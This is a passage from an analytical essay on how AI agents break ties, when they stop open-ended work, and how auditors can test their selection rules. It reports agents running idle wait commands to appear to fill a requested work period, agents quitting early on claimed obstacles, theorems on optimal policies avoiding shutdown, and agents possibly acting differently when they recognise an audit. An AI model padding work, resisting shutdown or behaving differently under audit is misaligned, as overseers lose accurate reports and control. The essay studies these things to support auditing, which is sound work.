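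*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) later measured the effect on probabilities across several chips, batch sizes and models. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those in between varied more. We would expect this from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If rounding shifts the gap between two scores by 0.01, a probability of 50% changes by about 0.25 of a percentage point, but one of 99% changes by only 0.01. Rounding therefore has the most influence when the model has little preference. The paper also notes that short answers are less exposed because they contain fewer tokens. A single tool call is short, but an agent that works for hours writes many tokens, and the leading candidates for any of them could be nearly tied.

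### Are these tie-breaks?

In an ordinary chess program, one part of the code scores the moves and another picks the first move with the top score, so you could find the tie-breaking rule by reading the code. A trained language model has no such division. The same network responds to price, praise and position, and combines everything into one score for each token. Being listed first may just be another thing that raises the score, as a lower price does.

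Order having its largest effect when the options are equal doesn't show that it is a tie-break, because a fixed bonus for the first position would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model adds 1.8 to the score of whichever tool comes first, and draws at temperature 1. It will pick the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, as in Wang's trials. If the second tool scores 6 higher before the bonus, the model will pick the first only 1.5% of the time, and order will seem to have stopped mattering. This matches Wang's finding that nano's order gap was zero when one tool covered the wrong region.

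The two accounts differ when one tool is slightly better than the other. Under a strict tie-breaking rule, the agent would always pick the second tool if it were even slightly better. If the first tool instead gets a bonus of 1.8, the agent still picks it 69% of the time when the second tool is better by 1.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, ran what was in effect a sweetening test. They showed models pairs of products that matched in every listed respect and raised the price of one step by step. At equal prices, every model nearly always took the first product. For the models that responded strongly to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

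The models in the first group come close to only breaking ties, much like the program that approximates AIXI and keeps its current answer unless another is ahead by more than 0.01. GPT-4o mini's preference costs too much to count as a tie-break if its user cares about money.

The last two models are harder to classify. The first position may outweigh a large difference in price, or these models may hardly respond to price at all, in which case they treat a cheap and an expensive product as tied. The same doubt applies to GPT-4.1 Nano in the simulated shop. It bought whatever it had viewed first, and neither ratings nor prices had a significant effect on its choices. This could be described as a tie-breaking rule applied to everything, but a user who wanted the cheaper or better product would consider it a failure.

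The best evidence of something like a tie-break comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among pairs with equal ratings, it favoured the cheaper product by 75 points and the product it had viewed second by only 11. When the researchers made the prices of the same pairs equal, the order effect rose to 47 points. The model had been choosing mostly by price, and it often fell back on viewing order once price no longer distinguished the products.

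No simple rule such as "take the first" describes these models. Nano favoured the first of two identical tools, but it favoured the second position when praise appeared beside an inadequate limit. GPT-4o leaned towards the first option in Buecheler and colleagues' trials and towards the second in the simulated shop. It may have favoured the second product in the shop because that product's page was already open when it decided, so buying it took fewer steps. If these preferences are tie-breaking rules, each holds only for a particular layout.

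Whether the agent is breaking a tie therefore depends on whose preferences we mean. If a user doesn't care which of two identical weather tools the agent calls, choosing by list order breaks a tie in the user's preferences, whatever happens inside the model. If choosing by list order makes the agent pay 14% more for the same headphones, it overrides one of the user's preferences. An even split between two products doesn't prove that the model is indifferent. As Buecheler and colleagues point out, an agent that always takes the first product will choose each one half the time if the experimenters keep swapping their positions.

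The models' explanations have so far been of little help in understanding their choices. Blankenstein and colleagues had each model write out brief reasoning before it called a tool, and a preliminary look found that this reasoning often included no reason for choosing that particular tool. Wang planned a test of reasoning traces but didn't run it. In the song experiment, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included popularity in every log where the agent could see the counts. Popularity can be a reason to recommend a song, but being first on a list is hardly a reason to call a tool. The absence of position from a model's reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that position had no effect, as it was with the passersby who compared identical stockings.

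## Agents told to keep improving a result with no natural stopping point

An agent told to buy headphones is finished once it has bought them. An agent told to make a program as fast as possible, or to polish a report, can nearly always try one more change, so it has to stop at some point without having been told when.

An agent has no best moment to stop if every further hour would improve the result, its goal includes no penalty for taking longer, and it can keep working indefinitely. Stopping is then always worse than working for another hour, just as drinking the ever-improving wine today was always worse than waiting until tomorrow. An agent that never stops may still be useful if it saves each improved version where its user can reach it. Its work is wasted only if it waits until it has finished to hand over the result, because it never finishes.

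Many tasks that look endless don't meet these conditions. A program's running time can't fall below zero, so the time an agent can save has a supremum, and an agent that gets within ε of it is ε-optimal. If the agent instead has to reduce the number of instructions the program executes, some version has the fewest, because the count is a whole number that can't fall below zero. Once the agent has found that version, all later stopping times are equally good, but it usually can't tell that it has found it, so it may carry on.

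### When the nth hour adds 1/n

Suppose an agent's first hour of work is worth 1, its second 1/2, its third 1/3, and its *n*th 1/*n*. The gains shrink towards zero, but their total grows without bound, because every doubling of the time adds at least 1/2 (about 0.69 in the long run). For example, hours 3 and 4 add at least 1/4 each, and hours 5 to 8 add at least 1/8 each. The total grows very slowly, passing 10 only after 12,367 hours, or about 17 months, and 20 after roughly 31,000 years.

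| Stopping rule | Hours worked | Total gain | Gain after a cost of 0.05 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 10 hours | 10 | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| Stop when the next hour would add less than 0.05 | 20 | 3.60 | 2.60 |
| Stop after 100 hours | 100 | 5.19 | 0.19 |

If working longer has no downside, 100 hours is better than 20, but 101 is better still. The threshold of 0.05 is no more principled than a round number of hours, since a threshold of 0.01 would be just as easy to set and would keep the agent working for 100 hours. Hour 20 adds exactly 0.05, so an agent that stops when the next hour would add "less than 0.05" works for 20 hours, while one that stops at "0.05 or less" works for 19.

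With an hourly cost of 0.05, the best times to stop are after 19 hours and after 20, which both give a net value of about 2.60. Each hour before the 20th adds more than it costs, the 20th adds exactly what it costs, and every later hour adds less. Working for 100 hours gives a net value of only 0.19, less than the 0.95 from working for one.

The threshold and the cost use the same number, but the cost changes what the user gets from each stopping time, while the threshold only determines when the agent stops. The threshold gives the right stopping time if an hour really costs the user 0.05, but it is arbitrary if an hour costs nothing.

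### What ends the work in practice

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally stops when its model judges that the work is done. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can also set a goal. A second, smaller model then checks whether the agent has met the goal after every turn, meaning each time the main model hands back control. If not, the agent starts another turn. Anthropic advises users to give a measurable end state, such as passing a set of tests, and to add a clause like "or stop after 20 turns" if they want to limit the run.

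A goal like "make this as fast as possible" gives the checking model no end state to check for, so something else will probably end the run, such as the turn limit, an exhausted credit balance, or a user pressing Ctrl+C. The conversation may also outgrow the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Claude Code then tries to shorten the conversation, and the goal ends if that fails.

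A context window can affect when an agent stops, even before the window is full. In its account of building long-running agents, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be the limit. The developers worked around this by starting a fresh agent with notes from the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early for this reason, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the restarts "dead weight". Changing the model can therefore lengthen a run even when the instruction and software stay the same.

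Other systems put the agent inside an outer loop. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) describes a popular one, the Ralph loop, which repeatedly prompts an agent with the same specification until it succeeds. This works for building a program that must run without crashing, but the loop never ends if the task has no criterion for success. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) instead describes a loop in which one agent writes and another criticises, and signals such as how much the answer has changed determine when to halt. It also has a fail-safe that ends the loop regardless of those signals.

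The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program gives an agent one file to change, one metric to improve and a fixed time for each experiment, Fortune (2026) reports. It doesn't limit the number of experiments. The instructions quoted by Verdent tell the agent to continue "indefinitely until you are manually stopped", so a run may continue overnight while its owner sleeps.

Models also differ in how readily they declare a task finished. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) tested them on building whole software projects. Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished in fewer than 100 turns on 49.0% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. GPT-5 failed to declare itself finished on 84.5% of tasks, often because it had paused to ask the user whether to go on. These projects had an end point, so many of the early finishes were mistakes. The same habits would be harder to call mistakes on open-ended work,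 where no stopping point is clearly too early.

### The same task with different time limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Each task has a time limit of 4 to 18 hours and no pass mark. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what is achievable. Cole and colleagues ran six models on every task at the full limit and at repeated halvings of it, down to 1/128, changing only the limit and the time stated in the instructions.

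| Model | Score at 1/128 of the limit | At 1/16 | At 1/4 | At the full limit | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 41.6 | 60–75% |

(Some runs slightly exceeded the limit because the software checked the time only between turns.)

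For the two GPT models, each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points, a roughly constant gain like that in the 1/*n* example. The score can't exceed 100%, but that ceiling isn't a practical stopping point. If the pattern continued, Astra would need about eleven more doublings to reach it, which would turn an eight-hour task into one of about two years.

The Claude models usually stopped on their own after using about the same share of their limit, whatever its size. An agent that stopped once its work was good enough, or once further gains had become small, would instead take about as long under a generous limit as under a very generous one.

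Cole and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on the aircraft task 48 times with an eight-hour limit and 96 times with a four-hour limit. No run reached its limit, but those with the eight-hour limit scored 14.3 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7). Of these 48 runs, 38 finished within four hours, so Opus could have worked as long under the shorter limit. It typically stopped after 1.1 hours when given the four-hour limit.

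The difference seems to come from how fast Opus used up its test flights. It had twelve, used all of them under either limit, and submitted its design soon after the last. The median time to the twelfth flight was 79 minutes with the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes with the four-hour limit. When Cole and colleagues raised the limit to sixteen hours, Opus spaced the flights much further apart, worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 2.5, and gained another 10.8 points. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen.

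On other tasks, Opus had a better reason to stop before the deadline, because too little time remained to make another change and check it fully. A deadline can therefore create a sensible stopping point slightly before it. That doesn't explain the aircraft runs, many of which ended with hours left.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) removed the time limits from 222 tasks and asked agents to work for a stated period. Each agent tried every task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. When asked to work 16 times as long, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times as long, but Claude Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. Most of these tasks have a natural end, such as answering a question. On the open-ended ones, the fitted trend implies that Fable worked about 8 times as long for the same 16-fold request, compared with 1.6 times on the rest.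 When Fable stops seems to depend mainly on the task if the task has a natural end, but much more on the requested time if it doesn't.

An agent can fill the requested time without doing useful work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. This followed the instruction to work for "a full" number of minutes, at least in elapsed time.

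### Taking away the option to stop

Researchers can also remove an agent's ability to finish early. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents had up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then removed the option to end the run and told the models to work in small steps. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the prompts changed along with the stopping rule, we can't tell how much of either difference came from the extra time. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised o1's score only to 26.0%.

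*Back to Basics* (2026) better isolates the habit of stopping. The researchers trained a web-browsing agent on short exercises that each ended with a step declaring the exercise done. The agent then stopped early on longer tasks. When they trained it on the same exercises without that step, it used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of runs. But its success rate on one set of tasks was 34.4%, compared with 39.2% with the step included, a difference that could easily be chance. The training had taught the agent when to stop, but stopping early wasn't the main reason it failed.

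A limit used in training can have more lasting effects. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers. To save money, developers usually limit the length of each attempt. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and gave no reward for attempts that reached the limit without an answer. They then compared it with the original model on competition problems, giving both models the same token allowance in each comparison.

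The trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original with an allowance of 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower with 64,000. With the larger allowance, the original model used about 27,000 tokens on average, while the trained one used about 5,000, although it could have used more.

Zavidnyi and colleagues used budget forcing to test whether the trained model was merely stopping too soon. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, in which software adds the word "Wait" when a model tries to finish, so that the model continues. In *s1*, this raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. It did not improve the trained Qwen model's accuracy with the 64,000-token allowance, although the model wrote thousands more tokens. The limit seems to have changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops.

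Competition problems have right answers, so a model that has solved one has a good reason to stop. The experiment is still relevant to open-ended work because it shows that a limit developers chose to save money can keep affecting a model after they remove it. This effect isn't always harmful. With the largest allowance, a version trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored only 1.0 point below the original on a set of programming problems, and used about 8,000 tokens instead of 38,000.

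### Does a real agent always have a best act?

Someone could object that no real agent faces an endless series of better options. An agent's machine will eventually fail, its user will run out of money, and it can produce only finitely many different files. A finite set of options with a complete and transitive ranking always has a best option. If the agent in the 1/*n* example can't work for more than 100 hours, its best act is to work for 100 hours.

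This is correct, but the limit determines what the agent does. With a limit of 10 hours, the same agent with the same goal would stop at 2.93 instead of 5.19. To predict when it will stop, we need to know the limit, which we can't work out from the goal.

People often set limits for reasons that have little to do with the goal. PaperBench uses a 12-hour limit "for practical reasons". *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people who wrote tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, based the time limits on the time and computing power they had used themselves. A limit that reflects what the work is worth is different, because it gives the agent a rough idea of how much time and computing power the work justifies.

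The objection also doesn't explain agents that stop well short of their limits. Under the four-hour limit, Opus could have spent longer on the test flights, as it did in most of the eight-hour runs, and would probably have produced a better aircraft. A best act may have existed, but Opus didn't take it. The stated limit influenced Opus even though it left time for a longer run.

How much the choice of stopping point matters depends mostly on how quickly the gains shrink. If the *n*th hour added 1/2^*n* instead of 1/*n*, an agent that stopped after 10 hours would lose less than 0.001 compared with one that worked forever. Gains also shrink quickly on some real tasks. On two of Cole and colleagues' tasks, sizing concrete buildings and arranging the functions in a program, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko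 found the same score at the longest and shortest requests on nearly two-thirds of tasks. In such cases, stopping at an arbitrary point does little harm, and stopping early saves money.

Continuing too long can also make the result worse. In Anthropic's experiments with web design, an agent revised each page 5 to 15 times, and the developer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. Keeping the earlier versions mostly solves this problem if somebody can tell which is best. In OWE-Bench, an agent's final submission scored on average less than 2 points below its best submission from the run.

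Stopping points matter much more when scores are still rising quickly. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent had to write new test tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model. It scored 0.184 when given 45 minutes and 0.541 when given 180, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. The agent needed the extra time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them. Anyone who saw only the 45-minute result would have underestimated the agent.

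Limits can also change which agent looks better. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one, but Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Buchanan and colleagues describe a 20-percentage-point gap between two agents that ran the same model, GPT 5.4, in different software. The gap closed when both had more time, so it mostly reflected speed.

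## Predicting and auditing a system whose selection rule is unknown

Knowing only an agent's preferences mostly helps an observer predict what it won't do. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 had to design the best aircraft it could within a time limit. Someone who knew the task but not the length of the limit could not have predicted when it would stop, but could have ruled out some outcomes, such as it handing in the starting design unchanged.

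An observer can sometimes predict what matters about an agent's behaviour just by knowing which acts its preferences leave open. Suppose a courier program can take fifty routes, and its preferences rule out all but three. If none of the three crosses a certain bridge, the program will stay off the bridge however it breaks ties, but if only one does, we can't tell whether the program will use the bridge. So it makes sense to begin by listing the remaining acts and checking whether they differ in anything we care about.

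(All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it prefers. The chess program Coko III, which shuffled its king instead of giving mate, was not.)

### What most goals lead to

Some researchers also want to predict agents whose goals are unknown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study agents in environments with finitely many states and acts. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure is, roughly, the best result an agent could get, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For agents that maximise average reward, this usually includes avoiding shutdown.

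The proof relies on every reward function having an optimal policy, which is true in its finite setting but not for the ever-improving wine, which needs a separate state for every day. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that very capable agents with a fixed goal about outcomes tend to cause disasters, and it also has to assume that an optimal policy exists.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. Their example is a version of Pac-Man simplified to three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, an agent that takes the best outcome survives.

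"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that the key property of an agent's decisions is that they can be retargeted. In its Pac-Man example, a decision procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if a single swap, such as exchanging the values of the ghost and the apple, turns every setting in which the agent favours death into one in which it favours fruit. Each setting that favours death then has its own partner that favours fruit, so the settings that favour death can't outnumber those that favour fruit. If *n* different swaps work and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least *n* times as many settings favour fruit as favour death. In this example *n* is 2, so at least twice as many settings favour fruit.

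Turner and Tadepalli show that this result holds for many selection rules, including picking at random among the best options, taking the best of a few options drawn at random, picking at random among all options above a threshold, and even seeking the worst outcome. A general theorem extends the result to any procedure whose decisions depend only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the larger set of options contains *n* copies of the smaller one.

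That condition excludes rules that depend on where an option stands in a list. The table compares four rules over the six settings.

| Selection rule | Settings that favour survival | Even | Settings that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Take the first outcome worth at least 3, with the ghost last | 6 | 0 | 0 |
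| Take the first outcome worth at least 3, with the ghost first | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The first two rules depend only on utilities, and the theorem holds for both. The second row shows how weak its guarantee can be. In four of the six settings, the agent is exactly as likely to die as to survive, and these cases don't count because the theorem compares only settings where one outcome is more likely. The last two rules have the same threshold and differ only in search order, yet the agent always survives under one and usually dies under the other.

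I would not take this as much comfort about power-seeking.

If staying on leads to 999 acceptable outcomes and shutdown is one more, a search order unrelated to power would put shutdown first one time in a thousand. But a designer controls the search order and could put shutdown first.

Turner and Tadepalli also note that the result doesn't cover a procedure that always does the same thing, or an agent too weak to reach the larger set. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning program DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can retarget it to the rooms beyond. They suspect that better training methods will be more retargetable. They don't see how to apply the result to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, so it doesn't yet help with endless series. "Most" refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, but designers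 don't choose reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues point out.

### Ties that follow a law

If we know how a planner searches, we can sometimes calculate how it will break ties. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (Dai and Zhang, 2026) does this for a planner that chooses from a continuous range of acts, such as steering angles. At each step, the planner draws *N* candidate acts at random, evaluates them exactly and takes the best.

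Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle equally well by steering 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right. The planner will almost never draw either angle exactly, so it ends up comparing a near miss on the left with a near miss on the right. The side with the closer miss wins. If nothing later in the drive depends on the side, then as *N* grows,

probability of left = *C*(left) / (*C*(left) + *C*(right)),

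where *C* measures how likely a random draw is to land close to the best value on that side. Suppose the draws are spread evenly, but errors on the left cost four times as much as errors of the same size on the right. The range of left-hand angles within any small loss of the best is then half as wide, so *C*(left) is half of *C*(right), and the planner goes left a third of the time.

The side usually matters later, because the planner will have to rely on random candidates again at the next step, and a near miss causes less loss in some places than in others. Dai and Zhang prove that the planner in effect adds the expected future loss from sampling to the present shortfall and takes the act with the lower total. In one of their examples, two acts tie and the simple formula gives each a probability of 0.5, but the planner takes one of them 75% of the time.

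When the peaks are smooth, the advantage an act needs to win reliably is about *N*^(−2/*d*) times a constant that depends on the problem, where *N* is the number of candidates and *d* is the number of quantities the planner chooses at once. Leaving the constant aside, with 100 candidates this is 1/10,000 if the planner chooses only a steering angle and 1/10 if it chooses four quantities. An act with an advantage well above this scale nearly always wins, while a smaller advantage only shifts the odds. So a planner with few candidates and many quantities to set will treat quite unequal acts almost as if they were tied.

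These results require exact evaluations, finitely many states, fresh candidates at every step and a large *N*. Language-model agents don't meet these conditions, and nobody has a comparable formula for them, so an observer has to infer their selection rules from their behaviour.

### Splitting behaviour into a preference and a rule

*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) shows when this is possible. It states two conditions for an agent that picks one item from every list it could face, and whose pick may depend on the list's order.

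1. If the agent doesn't pick an item, deleting that item from the list doesn't change the pick.
2. If we cut the list in two, let the agent pick from each part, and then let it pick between the two winners in their original order, it picks the same item as it would from the whole list.

The conditions are provably equivalent, so an auditor can test whichever is easier. An agent meets them exactly when its behaviour splits into a ranking, possibly with ties, and, for each group of tied items, a rule that takes either the first or the last, and there is only one such split.

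To find an agent's selection rule, the auditor offers each pair of items in both orders. If the agent picks A both times, A ranks above B. If it picks whichever comes first, the two tie and the agent breaks ties by taking the first item listed. If it picks whichever comes second, they tie and it takes the last. For an agent choosing among five tools, this takes 20 two-item lists. The auditor can use the results to predict the pick from all 300 longer lists, then check a sample of them.

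If an agent adds a fixed bonus to whichever option comes first, removing an option it didn't pick can change its choice. Suppose tools A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2 to an agent that adds 1.5 to the first tool listed. From the list A, B, C it picks C, because C's 2 beats A's 1.5. If we delete A, B moves up to first place, scores 2.5 and wins. An auditor can use this test to tell a position bonus from a real tie-breaking rule, even though both can produce the same results when two tools are equal.

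The test also works on logs that don't record the order. Rubinstein and Salant show that if the order is random, an agent that meets the conditions never picks an item less often after other items are removed from the menu. The agent with the bonus picks C two-thirds of the time when all three tools are listed in random order, but only half the time when A is removed.

The ranking this test produces may not be the agent's real one. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable item meets both conditions, so it appears indifferent among all acceptable items, even if it would prefer some of them on reflection. This doesn't affect predictions of its picks from lists, but it does matter for deciding whether the agent serves its user well. The theorem also assumes that the agent always gives the same answer to the same list, so an agent that chooses at random needs a statistical version of the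 test.

### An audit, step by step

The auditor changes only the order of the options. If the agent's picks follow position, order matters, at least in this layout. If the agent picks the same option in every position, that option probably has some real advantage for the agent.

Labels need to be tested separately from position, because an agent may favour the letter A rather than whichever option comes first. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites research on multiple-choice questions that found labels more influential than position. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found a position effect that didn't depend on letters. A Qwen model choosing among images still picked the first one in 51.8% of calls when meaningless two-character codes replaced the letters, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread.

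An audit that doesn't separate out choices decided by the order of the options can also hide how strong a preference is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined whether models prefer text written by models. In the typical case it examined, position decided 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to choose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among the items where order made no difference.

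How many trials does this take? Suppose the auditor offers two identical options and counts how often the agent picks the first. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and detects a real effect 80% of the time. If the true share is *p*, the number of trials is roughly

((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))².

| True split | Trials needed |
|---|---|
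| 86 to 14 | 13 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 55 to 45 | about 780 |
| 51 to 49 | about 19,600 |

The first row is the split that Wang found with identical tools. With so few trials, the formula slightly underestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives 15. A dozen or so trials are enough to find a strong habit but can't rule out a weak one. The trials must also be independent. Sending the same prompt 13 times at temperature 0 is closer to one trial than to 13, so the auditor should vary the request. An auditor who tests 20 pairs at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm, and may want a stricter level for each pair.

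Next, the auditor applies the **sweetening test** by improving one option slightly. It helps to first offer the improved version, A+, against plain A, to check that the agent responds to the improvement at all. The auditor then offers A+ against B, and A against an improved B, presenting each pair in both orders.

| The agent ... | A+ or A | A+ or B | A or B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| is indifferent between A and B | A+ | A+ | B+ |
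| prefers A by more than the improvement | A+ | A+ | A |
| can't compare A and B | A+ | Selection rule decides | Selection rule decides |
| doesn't respond to the improvement | Selection rule decides | As before | As before |

The last row needs a follow-up because the agent may have a position bonus or a margin larger than the improvement, or it may not care about the improvement at all. If the auditor raises the improvement in steps, an agent with a bonus will eventually respond, and the step at which it does measures how much the position is worth to it. An agent that doesn't notice prices, or doesn't believe the discount is real, will not respond.

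When an agent makes a long series of choices, the auditor should sweeten whole policies as well as single acts. Adding a penny to one of Fred's answers changes that answer, but the auditor learns nothing from the change about how much Fred values the prize.

**Varying the time limit.** To test what makes an agent stop open-ended work, the auditor can double and halve the time limit. If the agent stops at the same fraction of the limit each time, the limit determines when it stops. If it stops after the same number of hours, the more likely cause is a natural end to the task, a threshold or a fixed habit. The auditor can also change the limit stated in the instructions while keeping the real one fixed, which separates the effect of being told about a limit from the effect of reaching it.

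Varying a delay can reveal an agent's discount factor. Suppose an agent can have 4 units now or 8 units later. It waits if the delay is six steps but takes the 4 units if it is seven. If it discounts by a constant factor, that factor lies between 0.891 and 0.906, because 8 × 0.891^6 and 8 × 0.906^7 are both about 4.

An auditor can repeat a run without changing anything. If the agent behaves differently across runs at temperature 0, the likely causes are rounding and an environment that changes between runs. Above temperature 0, some variation is normal, and the steps where the runs diverge show where the agent had nearly equal options. The auditor needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, and 299 runs for one that occurs in 1%.

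Finally, the auditor repeats the earlier tests with a different chip, a different version of the serving software, and a new version of the model, changing one at a time. If the picks change when only the chip has changed, rounding was probably settling near-ties. If a new model reverses the order effect, the old audit no longer describes the system. Selection rules can change this easily, so it is worth keeping the test lists and rerunning them after every update.

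Such an audit describes behaviour only in the layouts it covers. An agent that recognises the audit may also behave differently during it.

### What test scores miss

Most tests of AI systems record a score, and tied acts have the same score, so a test can give full marks to two agents that never do the same thing. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gives a mild example of how a total can hide changes. When its researchers shuffled the answer choices in a law-school admission test, no model's accuracy changed significantly. But the smaller models' results changed on 25–30% of the questions, with about as many gains as losses. The researchers attribute this to random answering rather than to the position of the choices.

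One reason to care which act an agent takes when several score the same is that scores leave things out. Suppose an agent must free 10 gigabytes of disk space and can delete either temporary files or old backups. Either would free enough space, but the owner may badly miss the backups. The acts tie only under the goal the owner wrote down, not in the owner's preferences, and many ties will arise this way in practice.

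A second reason is that many copies of an agent may share a selection rule, and a habit that is harmless in one agent can cause problems when they all have it. Suppose 1,000 cars use the same navigation program to choose between two roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 100 cars on it. Each copy of the program plans as if the roads were empty, so it finds a tie. If every copy breaks the tie the same way, the trip takes 20 minutes instead of the 15 it would take if the cars split evenly.

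Selection rules also give influence to whoever arranges the options. If agents call the first of two identical tools 86% of the time, the owner of the registry can move 72% of the calls from one provider to the other by swapping two lines. Users are no worse off so far and have no reason to complain, but the owner can now sell the first position. Providers can also influence the choice through their tool descriptions. In an exploratory test with five tools, Wang found that three models picked the tool whose description had the most sales language in every trial, wherever it was in the list.

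### Remedies and their costs

A designer who doesn't like an agent's selection rule can replace it. (Choosing the replacement could start the regress that Jove faced with his machines, but a designer can end it by picking one.)

The simplest replacement is a published fixed order, such as alphabetical. Anyone can predict the result and check it afterwards. But a fixed order selects the same option every time, so providers will start to choose names beginning with A, and copies of the agent will all crowd onto the same road. Ordinary software should apply the order after the model has listed the acceptable options, because instructions to the model are less reliable. *GYROval* reports that telling models that the options are in random order doesn't remove their bias.

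Randomising spreads the picks evenly and removes most of the registry owner's influence. It also makes behaviour harder to reproduce, unless the software records the random numbers, and it suits single picks better than long plans, as with the chess programs. A designer can randomise the pick itself or only the order of the list. Hashemi and colleagues shuffled their list of song titles so that a habit of favouring early titles couldn't favour any particular song. But shuffling doesn't remove the habit. If one tool is slightly better, an agent with a strong position bonus will still often call the worse one, and this won't show in the even totals.

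Danan (2010) proves in *Randomization vs. Selection* that randomising between options that can't be compared may also cost money. Suppose an agent owns painting A and can't compare it with painting B, even if £1 is added to or subtracted from either. Whenever the agent holds A, a dealer offers to exchange it for B at no charge. Whenever the agent holds B, the dealer offers A back for £1. If the agent tosses a coin to decide on each offer, it swaps A for B and back again once every four offers on average, paying £1 each time. After 400 offers, it has one of the same two paintings and is about £100 poorer.

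An agent that was indifferent between the paintings would lose nothing. It might swap A for B on a coin toss, but it would refuse to pay £1 to swap back, because A at a cost of £1 is worse than B. An agent that can't compare the paintings can protect itself by deliberately choosing one and sticking to it. The two agents look the same until the sweetening test is run, which is a good reason to run it before adding a randomiser.

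A small bonus can break ties in a chosen direction. Leela's developers did something like this when they added an output for the length of the game. The bonus must be large enough to survive rounding but small enough not to outweigh a real difference. This is harder in long tasks, where a bonus of 0.001 a step adds up to 2 over 2,000 steps.

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a more ambitious version, in which a principal offers bonuses from a limited budget to steer an agent. In one example, the agent's favourite path gives it 8 and the principal 2, while a second path gives the agent 7 and the principal 3.5. With a budget of 1, the principal can raise the agent's reward on the second path to 8, which makes the two paths tie. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, so the principal gets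 3.5. If the agent chose the first path instead, the principal would still get 2.

They also prove that finding the best set of bonuses is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. They give fast approximate methods for two kinds of problem. They warn that two almost identical sets of bonuses can have very different results for the principal. In the example, a bonus of 0.99 achieves nothing, while one of 1.01 would have settled the agent's choice.

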